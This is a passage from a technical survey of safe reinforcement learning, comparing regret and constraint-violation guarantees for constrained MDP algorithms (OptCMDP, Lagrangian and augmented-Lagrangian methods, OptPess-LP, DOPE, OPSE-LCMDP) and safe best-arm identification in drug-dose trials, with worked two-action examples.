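| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 5,025 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 917 | 46 | 0 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 198 | 50 | 79 | 99 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 100 |

Direct exploration, shown in the last row, exceeds the limit by 0.9 in each of its 100 episodes, for a total violation of 90. Lowering x to 0.1 eliminates the violation and makes the search about nine times as long, but it hardly changes the regret, because most visits to s2 still come from the poor action. Lowering x further reduces regret, but the search time rises steeply as the learner comes to depend on chance visits. The cost limit therefore restricts how fast the learner can explore. If the limit b were 0.001 instead of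 0.1, the fastest search that satisfies it would take about 9,100 episodes.

The learner with x = 0.1 has no violation on any score, yet it incurs the full cost in about 92 episodes, compared with 100 for direct exploration. Its 92 episodes are spread over a longer period.

The weak violation of direct exploration is back to zero after 1,000 episodes, because 900 episodes of the best policy, which incurs no cost, offset the violation from the first 100.

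To choose x = 0.1, the learner must also know in advance that the good first action has zero cost and that the poor one has a cost of at most 1. Best-arm identification under safety constraints starts from this kind of assumption.

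## Optimistic planning and Lagrangian updates: when errors are allowed to cancel

Efroni and colleagues studied how small the total violation can stay when the learner knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities. They analysed four algorithms in this setting. OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus solve a linear programme before every episode, while OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP update a Lagrange multiplier instead, which takes much less computation. All four have regret and violation of order √K, but the two Lagrangian algorithms achieve this only for the weak sums, in which errors can cancel, while the two planning algorithms achieve it for the strong sums, in which they cannot.

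### OptCMDP: planning in the most favourable plausible model

OptCMDP repeats the following steps in every episode:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step, and averages the rewards, costs and transitions it has seen there.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each average. After n tries, the half-width for a reward or cost is √(L/n), where L is a logarithmic factor. For a transition with estimated probability p̂, it is of order √(p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + L/n, so near-certain and very rare transitions get narrower intervals.
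3. It replaces each reward by the upper end of its interval and each cost by the lower end.
4. It searches over all policies and all transition probabilities inside the intervals, and picks the combination with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most b.
5. It plays the resulting policy for one episode.

The fourth step is harder than the linear programme for a known CMDP. There the unknowns were the visit probabilities q_h(s,a), and the transition probabilities were given. Now both are unknown, and the flow equations multiply them together. Efroni and colleagues avoid the product by making it the unknown:

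z_h(s,a,s′) = q_h(s,a) · P_h(s′|s,a),

the probability of being in s at step h, taking action a and moving to s′. Summing z over s′ gives q back. The requirement that P_h(s′|s,a) lie within β of its estimate p̂ then becomes

(p̂ − β) Σ_y z_h(s,a,y) ≤ z_h(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) Σ_y z_h(s,a,y),

which is linear in z. The result is an "extended" linear programme, and division recovers both the policy and the chosen transition probabilities.

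Optimism guarantees that this programme has a solution whenever all the intervals contain the true values throughout learning, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The true transition probabilities are then among the candidates, and so is the optimal policy π*. Its true cost is at most b, and lowering the costs can only reduce that figure, so π* with the true transitions satisfies the programme's constraint. A learner that planned with plain averages would not have this guarantee. If the safest policy costs only slightly less than b, a small overestimate could make every policy appear to violate the constraint.

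The same argument explains why the bounds hold for the strong sums. Write Ṽ_r(π_k) and Ṽ_c(π_k) for the reward and cost that the programme calculates for its chosen policy. Since π* was available, Ṽ_r(π_k) is at least V*, and the constraint ensures that Ṽ_c(π_k) is at most b. Hence

V* − V_r(π_k) ≤ Ṽ_r(π_k) − V_r(π_k),

V_c(π_k) − b ≤ V_c(π_k) − Ṽ_c(π_k).

The right-hand sides are estimation errors for that episode's policy. If the errors in an episode are small in absolute value, the positive parts on the left are also small in that episode.

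Uncertainty about costs alone is enough to show where √K comes from. The error at the n-th try of an action in a given state and step is about 1/√n, and these errors add up to at most 2√n over n tries. K episodes contain KH tries, spread over SAH combinations of state, action and step, so the total is at most 2H√(SAK), apart from the logarithm. Uncertainty affects a policy only at the combinations it visits, and each visit reduces the uncertainty there. Unknown transitions add further factors but leave the order √K unchanged.

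In the two-action case, suppose the learner has tried each action n times and has seen the correct averages. With w = √(L/n), it treats the cost of A as 1 − w and the cost of B as −w. A policy that plays A with probability p then appears to cost p − w, so the programme allows p = 1/2 + w. With the paper's value of L for K = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, w is still about 0.08 after 5,000 tries of each action. The learner therefore exceeds the limit in every episode, rather than swinging from one side of it to the other, and the excess shrinks slowly. Its reward is above V* every time, so its strong regret is zero.

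### What the bonus version saves

The extended programme has on the order of S²AH unknowns, because z has an entry for every next state. OptCMDP-bonus reduces this to SAH. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is a reduction from about 800,000 unknowns to 8,000. It plans with the estimated transition probabilities directly and accounts for all the uncertainty with a bonus, which it adds to each reward and subtracts from each cost. The bonus is roughly the half-width for the cost plus H times the summed half-widths for the transitions, since a wrong transition can affect up to H steps of later reward or cost.

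The bound for OptCMDP-bonus has the same leading term as the bound for OptCMDP, but its term that does not depend on K is much larger. Let N be the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair. The constant term is (√N + H)H²SA for OptCMDP and S²H⁴A(NH + S) for OptCMDP-bonus. With S = N = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, these are about 53,000 and 440 million. No learner can lose more than H per episode, so a bound is informative only when it is below HK. Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, this takes about 50,000 episodes for OptCMDP and 45 million for OptCMDP-bonus.

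The large constant arises because bonuses add up along an episode and can push the calculated value of a policy far outside the possible range of 0 to H. Algorithms for unconstrained problems clip values to this range during backward induction. Efroni and colleagues could not find a way to do this inside a linear programme over visit probabilities, and left open whether an efficient method exists.

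### Learning a price

OptDual-CMDP avoids the linear programme altogether. In each episode it takes the current price λ_k and finds the policy with the highest optimistic value of reward minus λ_k times cost. It does this by backward induction, choosing the most favourable transition probabilities at each step. The algorithm then changes the price according to the estimated overrun:

λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + η(Ṽ_c(π_k) − b)]₊.

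The step size is η = Λ/(H√(IK)), where I is the number of constraints and Λ = (V* − V_r(π_safe))/ζ is the upper bound on the optimal Lagrange multiplier derived earlier from the Slater gap.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP does even less work per episode. It only evaluates its current policy, then shifts probability towards the actions that did better at the current price:

π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) · exp(η′ Q_k(s,a)),

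where η′ is a second step size and Q_k(s,a) is the optimistic value of taking a in s and following π_k afterwards, with cost charged at λ_k. The price update is as before, except that the algorithm also caps the price to keep Q_k bounded.

Both algorithms control violation through the same piece of arithmetic. Adding up the price updates, and remembering that the cut-off at zero can only raise the price, gives

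Σ_k (Ṽ_c(π_k) − b) ≤ λ_{K+1}/η.

If the multiplier stays bounded and η is of order 1/√K, the left-hand side is at most of order √K. But the left-hand side is a signed sum, and the multiplier is a running total in which an underrun cancels an equal overrun, so individual policies can exceed the limit even when the multiplier is steady.

### Why the price overshoots

OptDual-CMDP becomes the alternating learner in the two-action case. Suppose it knows the rewards and costs, and let K = 10,000, so that η = 0.01. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. While it is below 1, the best response is A, which exceeds the limit by 1/2 and raises the multiplier by 0.005. The multiplier reaches 1 after 200 episodes. From then on, the learner alternates between B, which lowers the multiplier by 0.005, and A, which raises it again. The weak violation is 100, or √K, all from the first 200 episodes. The strong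 violation is 2,550.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy gradually, which might be expected to prevent the swings. In this example it only slows them down. Let both step sizes be 0.01 and cap the price at H/ζ = 2. (Efroni and colleagues set the cap at Λ, and remark that a higher cap also works. In this example Λ is exactly 1, and a price that cannot exceed 1 never makes B more attractive than A, so the cap does have to be higher.) The learner starts with p = 1/2 and a price of 0, and then goes through the following cycle:

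- While the price is below 1, A is the more attractive action and p rises. By the time the price reaches 1, p is about 0.90.
- The policy is now far over the limit, so the price keeps rising. It makes A unattractive and p falls, but the price stops rising only when p is back at 1/2. By then it is close to 2.
- At that price B is much the better choice, so p continues down to about 0.10, while the price falls back towards 0.

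One cycle takes about 1,400 episodes. The Lagrange multiplier rises by 2 in each cycle, in steps of 0.01 times the overrun, so the overruns add up to 200. Over 10,000 episodes the strong violation is about 1,400, while the weak violation never exceeds 200. Halving both step sizes doubles both the length of each cycle and its total overrun, so the average overrun per episode stays the same. Müller and colleagues saw the same thing in the simulations in their 2024 paper, where a larger learning rate made the standard algorithms oscillate faster but did not change the size of the swings.

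Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the overshoot using control engineering. A Lagrange multiplier that accumulates past constraint violations is an integral controller, like a thermostat that sets the heating by adding up how cold the room has been. Its output keeps rising until the error changes sign, so it lags the error by a quarter of a cycle. They observed this lag between the constraint violation and the multiplier when they trained a simulated robot, and the oscillations continued throughout training.

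Their analysis builds on a 1988 result by Platt and Barr for small, continuous updates, which follow the equation of an oscillator:

ẍ + Mẋ + α g(x)∇g(x) = 0.

Here x stands for the quantities that the learner adjusts, g for the constraint error and α for the learning rate of the multiplier λ. The damping M is the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, their curvature there is zero and nothing damps the oscillations. Reward and cost are nonlinear in a neural network's parameters, so some damping is possible, but it may not be enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes oscillation as a serious issue for simple Lagrangian versions of common algorithms. Stooke and colleagues add damping by letting the multiplier also respond to the current constraint violation and its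 rate of change, and later work adds damping by adding curvature to the objective.

### Equal rates, different guarantees

The table gives the leading terms that Efroni and colleagues report, without logarithms.

| Algorithm | Work per episode | Sums bounded | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | linear programme, about S²AH unknowns | strong | √(SNH⁴K) | √(SNH⁴K) |
| OptCMDP-bonus | linear programme, about SAH unknowns | strong | √(SNH⁴K) | √(SNH⁴K) |
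| OptDual-CMDP | backward induction | weak | √((SNH² + Λ²I)H²K) | (1 + 1/Λ)√(ISNH⁴K) |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | evaluation of one policy | weak | √((SNH² + Λ²I²H²)H²K) | (1 + 1/Λ)√(ISNH⁴K) + I√(H⁴K) |

These terms lack a factor of √A that appears in the corresponding bound in Müller and colleagues' 2023 paper. The calculations here include that factor.

Weak bounds are enough if the output can be a mixture of policies, so all four algorithms identify an ε-optimal policy under relaxed feasibility. They need about C/ε² episodes, with C = SNAH⁴, plus the terms in Λ and I for the Lagrangian methods. With S = N = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, C/ε² is 400 million episodes, a hundred times the estimate from the best unconstrained bound. Part of the gap comes from the analysis, since later authors removed a factor of √H from the regret by treating variance more carefully. The mixture may not be strictly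 feasible. In the two-action case, every policy that OptCMDP plays slightly exceeds the limit, and so does their mixture.

The difference between strong and weak bounds matters when the user wants to run one of the stored policies. After OptCMDP, the user can find a good one by drawing policies at random and testing them, though the guarantee needs 36 times as many episodes. After OptDual-CMDP, testing may not help, because its policies are deterministic and in the two-action case it stores only "always A" and "always B". Some of OptPrimalDual-CMDP's policies are good in that example, since p is within 0.05 of 1/2 in about 6% of episodes, but its theorem does not guarantee this in general.

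Efroni and colleagues thought the weaker guarantee was a property of their Lagrangian algorithms, not a flaw in the proof. They left open whether any Lagrangian method could do better.

### OptAug-CMDP: a price with a quadratic penalty

The first positive answer came from Müller and colleagues in 2023. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses what optimisation theory calls an augmented Lagrangian. In each episode it looks for the policy that maximises

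V_r(π) − (1/2η_k) · ([λ_k + η_k(V_c(π) − b)]₊)²,

with optimistic estimates in place of the true values, and then updates the price in the usual way with step size η_k.

The squared term makes the best response change smoothly with the multiplier λ. In the two-action case with known rewards and costs, the objective is p − (1/2η)([λ + η(p − 1/2)]₊)², which is maximized at p = 1/2 + (1 − λ)/η if this lies between 0 and 1. With η = 10 and λ starting at 0, the learner plays p = 0.6 in the first episode. The multiplier then rises by 10 × 0.1 to exactly 1, and the learner plays p = 1/2 from the second episode on.

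OptAug-CMDP, like OptCMDP, achieves strong regret and strong violation of order √(NSAH⁴K). However, backward induction no longer solves the inner problem because of the squared term, so the algorithm approximates the solution by solving a series of ordinary planning problems. Reaching accuracy ε_k takes on the order of η_k·IS²AH/ε_k of these problems. In the proof, η_k grows like k^2.5 and ε_k shrinks at the same rate, so this number can grow like k⁵.

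It also needs a policy already known to be strictly within the limit, and a lower bound on the gap between that policy and the limit. It plays this policy for a long first phase, without violating the constraint, until the estimated model is accurate enough to confirm a fixed share of the gap. This keeps the optimal Lagrange multiplier bounded in every later episode. With the sizes used above, a gap of 1 and a share of one half, the first phase takes about 16 million episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants.

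### CPD-PO: switching the price on and off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) removed both requirements. Its algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the Lagrange multiplier afresh in each episode instead of accumulating it. After playing a policy, CPD-PO sets the multiplier to (H + 1)/ζ if the optimistic estimate of that policy's cost is over the limit, and to 0 otherwise. It then passes the reward minus the cost times the multiplier to PO-DB, an existing policy-optimisation algorithm. Because the multiplier can jump between these two values, CPD-PO needs an algorithm like PO-DB that can handle rewards that change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

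The guarantee for PO-DB covers the sum over episodes of

G_k = L(π*, λ_k) − L(π_k, λ_k),

the amount by which the policy falls short of π* at that episode's price. PO-DB keeps this sum to order √K. It is a signed sum too, but the choice of price ensures that no term is negative, apart from estimation errors. There are two cases:

- If π_k respects the limit, the price is 0 and G_k = V* − V_r(π_k), which is at least zero.
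- If π_k exceeds the limit by x, it can earn at most λ*x more than V*, and λ* is at most H/ζ. The penalty is (H + 1)x/ζ. So G_k is at least (H + 1)x/ζ − Hx/ζ = x/ζ.

Because none of the terms is negative, they cannot cancel. G_k is at least as large as the positive part of the shortfall, so the strong regret is at most ΣG_k. Each overrun x is at most ζG_k, so the strong violation is at most ζΣG_k. This also explains the "+1" in the penalty coefficient, which makes an overrun count against the learner even when it earns the largest possible extra reward.

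In the two-action case, the high value of the Lagrange multiplier is 4. Suppose the learner replaces PO-DB with the simple multiplicative update and a step size of 0.01. When p is at or below 1/2, the multiplier is 0 and p rises slowly. When p is above 1/2, the penalized reward of A is 1 − 4 = −3, so p falls three times as fast. As a result, p stays between about 0.495 and 0.5025, and the strong violation over 10,000 episodes is about 6. In CPD-PO, then, the multiplier jumps while the policy changes slowly, whereas in OptDual-CMDP the policy jumps between A and B while the multiplier changes slowly.

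The algorithm must know the Slater gap ζ but not a policy that attains it. Its bounds are looser than OptCMDP's in everything except K. In the notation used here, the strong violation bound is of order I·H⁴S√(AK), and the strong regret bound is 1/ζ times that. With one constraint and N = S, the violation bound is H² times OptCMDP's, or 100 times when H = 10.

### OMDPD: a penalty that never falls

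*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prevents cancellation by using a penalty weight that never decreases. Its algorithm, OMDPD, adds each overrun to a running total λ and ignores underruns. The penalty weight is proportional to exp(βλ), with β of order 1/√K. The proof shows that exp(βλ) is at most of order K, because the learner can gain at most that much reward by breaking the limit. Taking logarithms shows that the total overrun λ is at most of order √K·log K.

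This argument does not use the Slater gap, so the bound holds even if no policy stays strictly below the limit. It also covers costs that an adversary changes from one episode to the next, provided the learner sees the full cost function after each episode. The learner is then compared with the best policy that meets the limit in every episode.

Zuo and colleagues list OMDPD as having strong regret of order √K, but the theorem bounds the signed sum and only the violation is strong. When the costs are fixed and the Slater gap is positive, the stronger statement follows from the limit of λ* on the reward gained per unit of violation:

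strong regret ≤ weak regret + λ* × strong violation.

Both terms on the right are of order √K. Without a Slater gap, λ* may be unbounded and this step fails.

OMDPD updates the occupancy measure directly, so each episode requires an optimisation over the whole set of plausible visit probabilities. This gives up much of the computational advantage that motivated using a Lagrange multiplier. Zhu and colleagues tested OMDPD for 3,000 episodes on a random problem with five states, three actions and five steps, and its total constraint violation grew more and more slowly. They plotted no other algorithm for comparison.

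Zuo and colleagues note that none of these three algorithms comes with a guarantee for its last policy.

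## Learning inside a known safe set: low regret and best-option search compared

In the two-action case, OptCMDP exceeds the limit in every episode because it plans as if uncertain costs were as low as the data allow. A learner that must respect the limit from the first episode has to assume that costs are as high as the data allow, and it needs a starting policy already known to be safe. Researchers have imposed this requirement on learners that aim for low regret and on learners that search for the best option. In both cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never chooses anything over the limit during the run.

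### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner a policy π₀ and its expected cost, which lies strictly below the limit b. Write ζ₀ = b − V_c(π₀) for the distance between them. It equals the Slater gap ζ if π₀ is the safest policy there is, and is smaller otherwise. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following in each episode:

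1. It averages the rewards, costs and transitions it has seen so far.
2. It adds a margin to each estimated cost. After n tries, the margin is (1 + HS)·√(L/n), where L is a logarithmic factor. This covers errors in the cost itself and in the transition probabilities.
3. It works out the pessimistic cost of π₀ from these raised estimates. If the result is not yet below the midpoint between V_c(π₀) and b, it plays π₀.
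4. Otherwise it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most b, and uses a linear programme with about SAH unknowns to find the one with the highest optimistic reward.

As long as the confidence intervals hold, the pessimistic cost of a policy is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is within the limit.

The starting policy has to be strictly safe. Playing π₀ repeatedly brings its pessimistic cost down towards V_c(π₀). If V_c(π₀) were exactly b, the pessimistic cost would never get below b, and the learner could never justify playing anything else. When ζ₀ is positive, the pessimistic cost of π₀ eventually falls below b, and so do the pessimistic costs of policies close to it.

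The two-action case shows how the safe set then grows. Let π₀ be "always B", so that ζ₀ = 1/2, and suppose that only the costs are uncertain. For K = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, L is about 15. The learner plays B for 240 episodes, until the margin on B's cost has fallen to 1/4. It has not yet tried A, whose pessimistic cost is nearly 4, so at first it can play A in only 5–7% of episodes. Each try narrows the margin on A's cost, so the learner can play A with a higher probability p and try it more often. By episode 1,000, p is about 0.32, and by episode 10,000 it is about 0.445. The learner never exceeds the limit, and its regret is about 1,100.

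Some of this caution is unnecessary, because OptPess-LP does not cap its cost estimates even though no cost can exceed 1. A learner that capped A's pessimistic cost at 1 could start with p = 1/3 after the first 240 episodes.

The learner can test A only because the limit applies to expected cost. If every episode had to cost less than 1/2, it could never try A.

### What the starting policy's distance from the limit costs

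OptCMDP's regret bound relies on the optimal policy π* always being a candidate. π* may fail a pessimistic test, because its true cost can be as high as b and the margins then push the estimate above b. Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the learner with a mixture of π* and π₀.

Suppose the pessimistic cost of π* is too high by u, while π₀ passes with ζ₀/2 to spare. A mixture that follows π₀ with probability

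x = u / (u + ζ₀/2)

and π* otherwise just passes. It earns at most xH less than π*. To make up for this, the algorithm adds an extra reward bonus of 2H/ζ₀ for each unit of u. The mixture follows π* with probability 1 − x, so it collects at least (1 − x)·(2H/ζ₀)·u, which works out to exactly xH. The policy that the learner actually picks looks at least as good as this mixture, so its optimistic reward is at least V*.

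The larger bonus also makes the learner overrate uncertain policies, by a factor of order H/ζ₀. This factor carries over to the regret, which is of order

(H³/ζ₀) · √(S³AK).

The regret bound also has a constant term for the episodes spent on the starting policy π₀, which number at most about H⁴S³A/ζ₀² for ζ₀ up to 1. Halving ζ₀ doubles the leading term of the regret bound and quadruples the limit on episodes spent on π₀. The ratio H/ζ₀ has the same form as the bound on the Lagrange multiplier λ* because both describe how much reward the learner may have to give up to lower the cost by one unit.

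Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that every known algorithm that stays safe throughout has regret of order √K/ζ₀. They cite a lower bound for bandits that is the larger of √(AK) and 1/ζ₀². Some dependence on the distance ζ₀ is therefore unavoidable, but it is not known whether the factor 1/ζ₀ has to multiply √K.

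A learner that never violates the constraints can turn low regret into a returned policy more simply. No term of its regret is negative, so a policy drawn at random from those it played is strictly feasible and, as in the unconstrained problem, close to optimal with good probability.

### A constant violation without a safe policy

With OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the learner only needs to know that some policy has an expected cost of b − ζ₀, not which one. The learner can't avoid exceeding the limit at first, so the aim is to keep the total violation below a constant that does not depend on K.

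The algorithm charges a price on cost, as OptDual-CMDP does, and finds its policy by backward induction. It uses optimistic cost estimates and puts all its pessimism into a safety margin ε_k, which tightens the limit in episode k and shrinks roughly like 1/√k. The price goes up by the estimated overrun plus ε_k. Adding up the updates gives

Σ_k (V_c(π_k) − b) ≤ (sum of estimation errors) + λ_{K+1} − Σ_k ε_k.

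The estimation errors add up to at most about 8H²·√(S³AK log K), while the margins add up to about 10H²·√(S³AK log K). The difference between these sums grows like √(K log K), faster than the Lagrange multiplier term, which grows like √K. The right-hand side therefore stops growing after a certain number of episodes.

This is a bound on weak violation, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues take the positive part only after summing over episodes. The strong violation can still grow in proportion to K, and it must do so in the two-action case. There the learner, like OptDual-CMDP, plays only "always A" or "always B". To keep regret of order √K, it must play A in nearly half of all episodes, and each of these exceeds the limit by 1/2. The strong violation is therefore close to K/4 or more.

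The constant is also large. Its main term is of order H⁵S³A/ζ₀², which is about 400 million, ignoring logarithms, for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ζ₀ = 1. OptCMDP's strong bound of order √K stays below that value for about the first 40 billion episodes.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the strong sum by a constant. Its learner starts without a safe policy and may exceed the limits during an initial estimation phase, but every later policy is safe. The total violation is therefore at most the number of estimation episodes times the largest possible violation in one episode, however long learning continues. The learner returns an average of its later policies, computed in a representation where the safe set is convex, so the returned policy is also safe. FlexDOME, a later method, also starts without a safe policy and relies on shrinking safety margins.

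Other recent work allows total constraint violation to grow during learning. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) requires only that a safe policy exists. It limits the expected cost at each step separately, so a low-cost step cannot offset a high-cost one, and it bounds the sum of the amounts above the limits. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its cumulative bounds do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

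### Are these methods too cautious?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved their bounds but ran no experiments. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it performed very badly. Its regret grew linearly for a long time because it kept choosing the starting policy. They attribute this to its pessimism about costs, which discourages the exploration that would reduce the uncertainty.

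Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the cost margins and the enlarged reward bonus but, like OptCMDP, can also choose the most favourable transition probabilities inside the confidence intervals. This second kind of optimism lets more policies pass the cost test. A policy that passes under favourable transitions might exceed the limit under the true ones, but the margin on each cost already includes H times the uncertainty about the transitions, and Bura and colleagues show that this covers the difference. DOPE therefore violates no constraint in any episode, with probability at least 1 − 5δ.

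DOPE plays π₀ for a fixed first phase of about S²AH⁴/ζ₀² episodes. Its regret bound is of order (SH³/ζ₀)·√(AK), which is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S and is H/ζ₀ times OptCMDP's. With the sizes used above and ζ₀ = 1, the first phase takes about 4 million episodes, compared with 40 million for OptPess-LP, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on two small problems, averaging over 20 runs. One has three states in a circle and six steps per episode. The other simulates a device that plays streamed media from a buffer of up to 20 packets. In each of ten steps, the learner chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times on average. The starting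 policy was the best one under a limit five times as strict.

On both problems, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, while OptCMDP exceeded it by a large amount. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then as √K. On the streaming problem, OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had begun to flatten. OptCMDP's regret flattened fastest because it was free to explore. DOPE's regret was moderately lower when its starting policy was closer to the limit. These results are evidence that DOPE fixes the particular fault of OptPess-LP, though the problems had at most 21 states.

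### Safe episodes with many states

The linear programmes in OptPess-LP and DOPE grow with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues remove this dependence for linear CMDPs, where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in d known features. Previous algorithms for this setting either exceeded the limit during learning or guaranteed safety only under a stricter rule that applies to every step. The stricter rule can exclude good policies, such as one that lets a drone use a lot of power for a moment when its battery will still last the flight.

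Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

exp( (optimistic reward value − λ × pessimistic cost value) / κ ),

where κ is a small constant. A high price λ favours cautious actions. In each episode the algorithm first tests the policy for the highest allowed price, and plays π₀ if even that policy's pessimistic cost is over the limit. Otherwise it tests the policy for λ = 0 and plays it if it passes. If it fails, the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval of possible prices to find nearly the lowest price that passes.

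Because κ is positive, the action probabilities change smoothly with the Lagrange multiplier, so with two actions the policy can mix A and B in any proportion instead of jumping between "always A" and "always B". The algorithm also chooses the multiplier afresh in each episode, regardless of past overruns and underruns.

DOPE plays π₀ for a number of episodes fixed in advance, whereas OPSE-LCMDP plays it only while its estimate of π₀'s cost is still too uncertain. Kitamura and colleagues show that OPSE-LCMDP plays π₀ in at most about d³H⁴/ζ₀² episodes, times a logarithm of K. Its regret is of order (1/ζ₀)·√(d⁵H⁸K), with zero violation in every episode. With ten features, ten steps and four actions, this regret bound is lower than DOPE's only when there are more than about 1,600 states.

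| Algorithm | Known at the start | Regret, leading term | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | π₀ and its cost | (H³/ζ₀)√(S³AK) | zero in every episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy | (H³/ζ₀)√(S³AK) | weak sum at most a constant |
| DOPE | π₀ and its cost | (H³/ζ₀)√(S²AK) | zero in every episode |
| OPSE-LCMDP | π₀ and its distance ζ₀ from the limit | (1/ζ₀)√(d⁵H⁸K) | zero in every episode |

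### Finding the best drug without an unsafe dose

Best-arm identification with safety constraints has the same rule but a different goal. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) describes a trial that compares several drugs. The scientist knows a low safe dose of each drug, but a drug may become effective only at higher doses, some of which are harmful. The task is to find the drug that works best at its highest safe dose, without giving any patient an unsafe dose.

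In the simplest version, a dose a of drug i has an average effect of aθ_i and an average harm of aμ_i, and the average harm must not exceed b. The highest safe dose is b/μ_i, and its effect is bθ_i/μ_i. The scientist knows neither θ_i nor μ_i. The limit applies to every dose, so harmless doses cannot offset a dangerous one. The scientist limits harm by reducing the dose, whereas a policy in a CMDP can do so by taking a harmful action with small probability.

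The algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, works in rounds and halves its error tolerance each time. In every round it does the following:

1. It gives each remaining drug repeatedly at the highest dose it has proved safe, and estimates both slopes, θ_i and μ_i.
2. It uses the highest plausible harm slope to compute a new safe dose, and the lowest plausible one to compute a dose that is certainly at or over the limit.
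3. It combines these doses with the range of plausible effect slopes to get a lower and an upper bound on what the drug can achieve safely.
4. It drops every drug whose upper bound is below the best lower bound.

The safe dose rises quickly. For a drug with μ = 1 and a limit of 1, it goes from a starting dose of 0.1 to 0.17, 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92 in four rounds if the estimates happen to be exact. At higher doses, the same measurement noise also causes a smaller error in the estimated slope.

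Step 4 must rule out drugs at doses the learner has not been able to test, so it relies on the straight-line model. Suppose one drug has θ = 1 and μ = 1, another has θ = 1 and μ = 5, and the learner's slope estimates are correct but certain only to within 0.4. The first drug can then achieve at least 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 and the second at most 1.4/4.6 = 0.30, so the learner can drop the second drug without ever giving it at its highest safe dose.

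### The extra term for safety

The familiar 1/Δ_i² tries for ruling out arm i are no longer enough under a safety limit. With Δ_i now the gap between the best safe effects, Wang and colleagues prove that any learner needs on average at least about

log(1/δ) · Σ_i (1 + θ₁²/μ₁² + θ_i²/μ_i²) / Δ_i²

tries, where drug 1 is the best and the sum runs over the others. The two added fractions are the cost of locating each drug's highest safe dose. When every drug becomes unsafe at some available dose, SafeBAI-Linear matches this bound up to constants, logarithms and terms that do not depend on the gaps.

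The lower bound also applies to a learner that may use every safe dose from the start, as long as it isn't told that these are exactly the safe doses. The extra term therefore comes mostly from not knowing where the limit lies. Having to approach the limit from below adds only lower-order terms, which grow more slowly than any power of 1/(harm at the starting dose).

In the first experiment, the limit was 1. The best drug had θ = 1 and μ = 1, the second had θ = 0.9 and μ = 1.5, and the rest had θ = 1 and μ = 5, so their best safe effects were 1, 0.6 and 0.2. With ten drugs, the safety terms raise the sum in the lower bound from about 19 to 40, so learning each drug's safe limit roughly doubles the task.

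For 5, 10 and 20 drugs, SafeBAI-Linear needed clearly fewer tries than Safe-LTS, which minimises regret under a safety limit, and SafeOpt, which optimises an unknown function safely. Wang and colleagues had to add stopping rules to these two existing methods because neither was designed to stop once it had identified the best arm. All three methods always found the best drug and never gave an unsafe dose. Wang and colleagues suggest that Safe-LTS and SafeOpt used extra tries to find the highest safe dose of poor drugs.

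### When safe tests cannot settle the question

Real dose-response curves are seldom straight lines. Wang and colleagues also treat the case where the learner knows only that effect and harm increase with the dose and that harm does not rise too steeply. The learner then cannot rule out a drug as the best option by testing safe doses. The drug's harm curve might be almost flat just below the limit, and then the highest safe dose could be much larger than any tried so far and have a much larger effect.

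The second algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, is therefore allowed to exceed the limit b by a small amount ε_safe. Once it finds a dose whose harm is certainly above b but at most b + ε_safe, the effect at that dose is an upper bound on the drug's effect at any safe dose. The number of tries includes a term that grows like 1/ε_safe², so a smaller allowance makes the search longer. A regret learner doesn't need to exceed the limit, because it can leave a drug's best safe effect uncertain as long as it keeps choosing good drugs.

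In simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many tries as SafeOpt. These results have little relevance to medicine, because the simulated harm follows an S-shaped curve that equals 1/2 at dose zero and the limit is 0.3, so every safe dose is negative.

### Testing an arm that pays nothing

In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023), each arm is a list of d numbers, and its reward and cost are both linear in them, so pulling one arm also teaches the learner about others. The learner can pull an arm at reduced strength, which scales down its reward and cost together, and it knows one strength at which every arm is safe.

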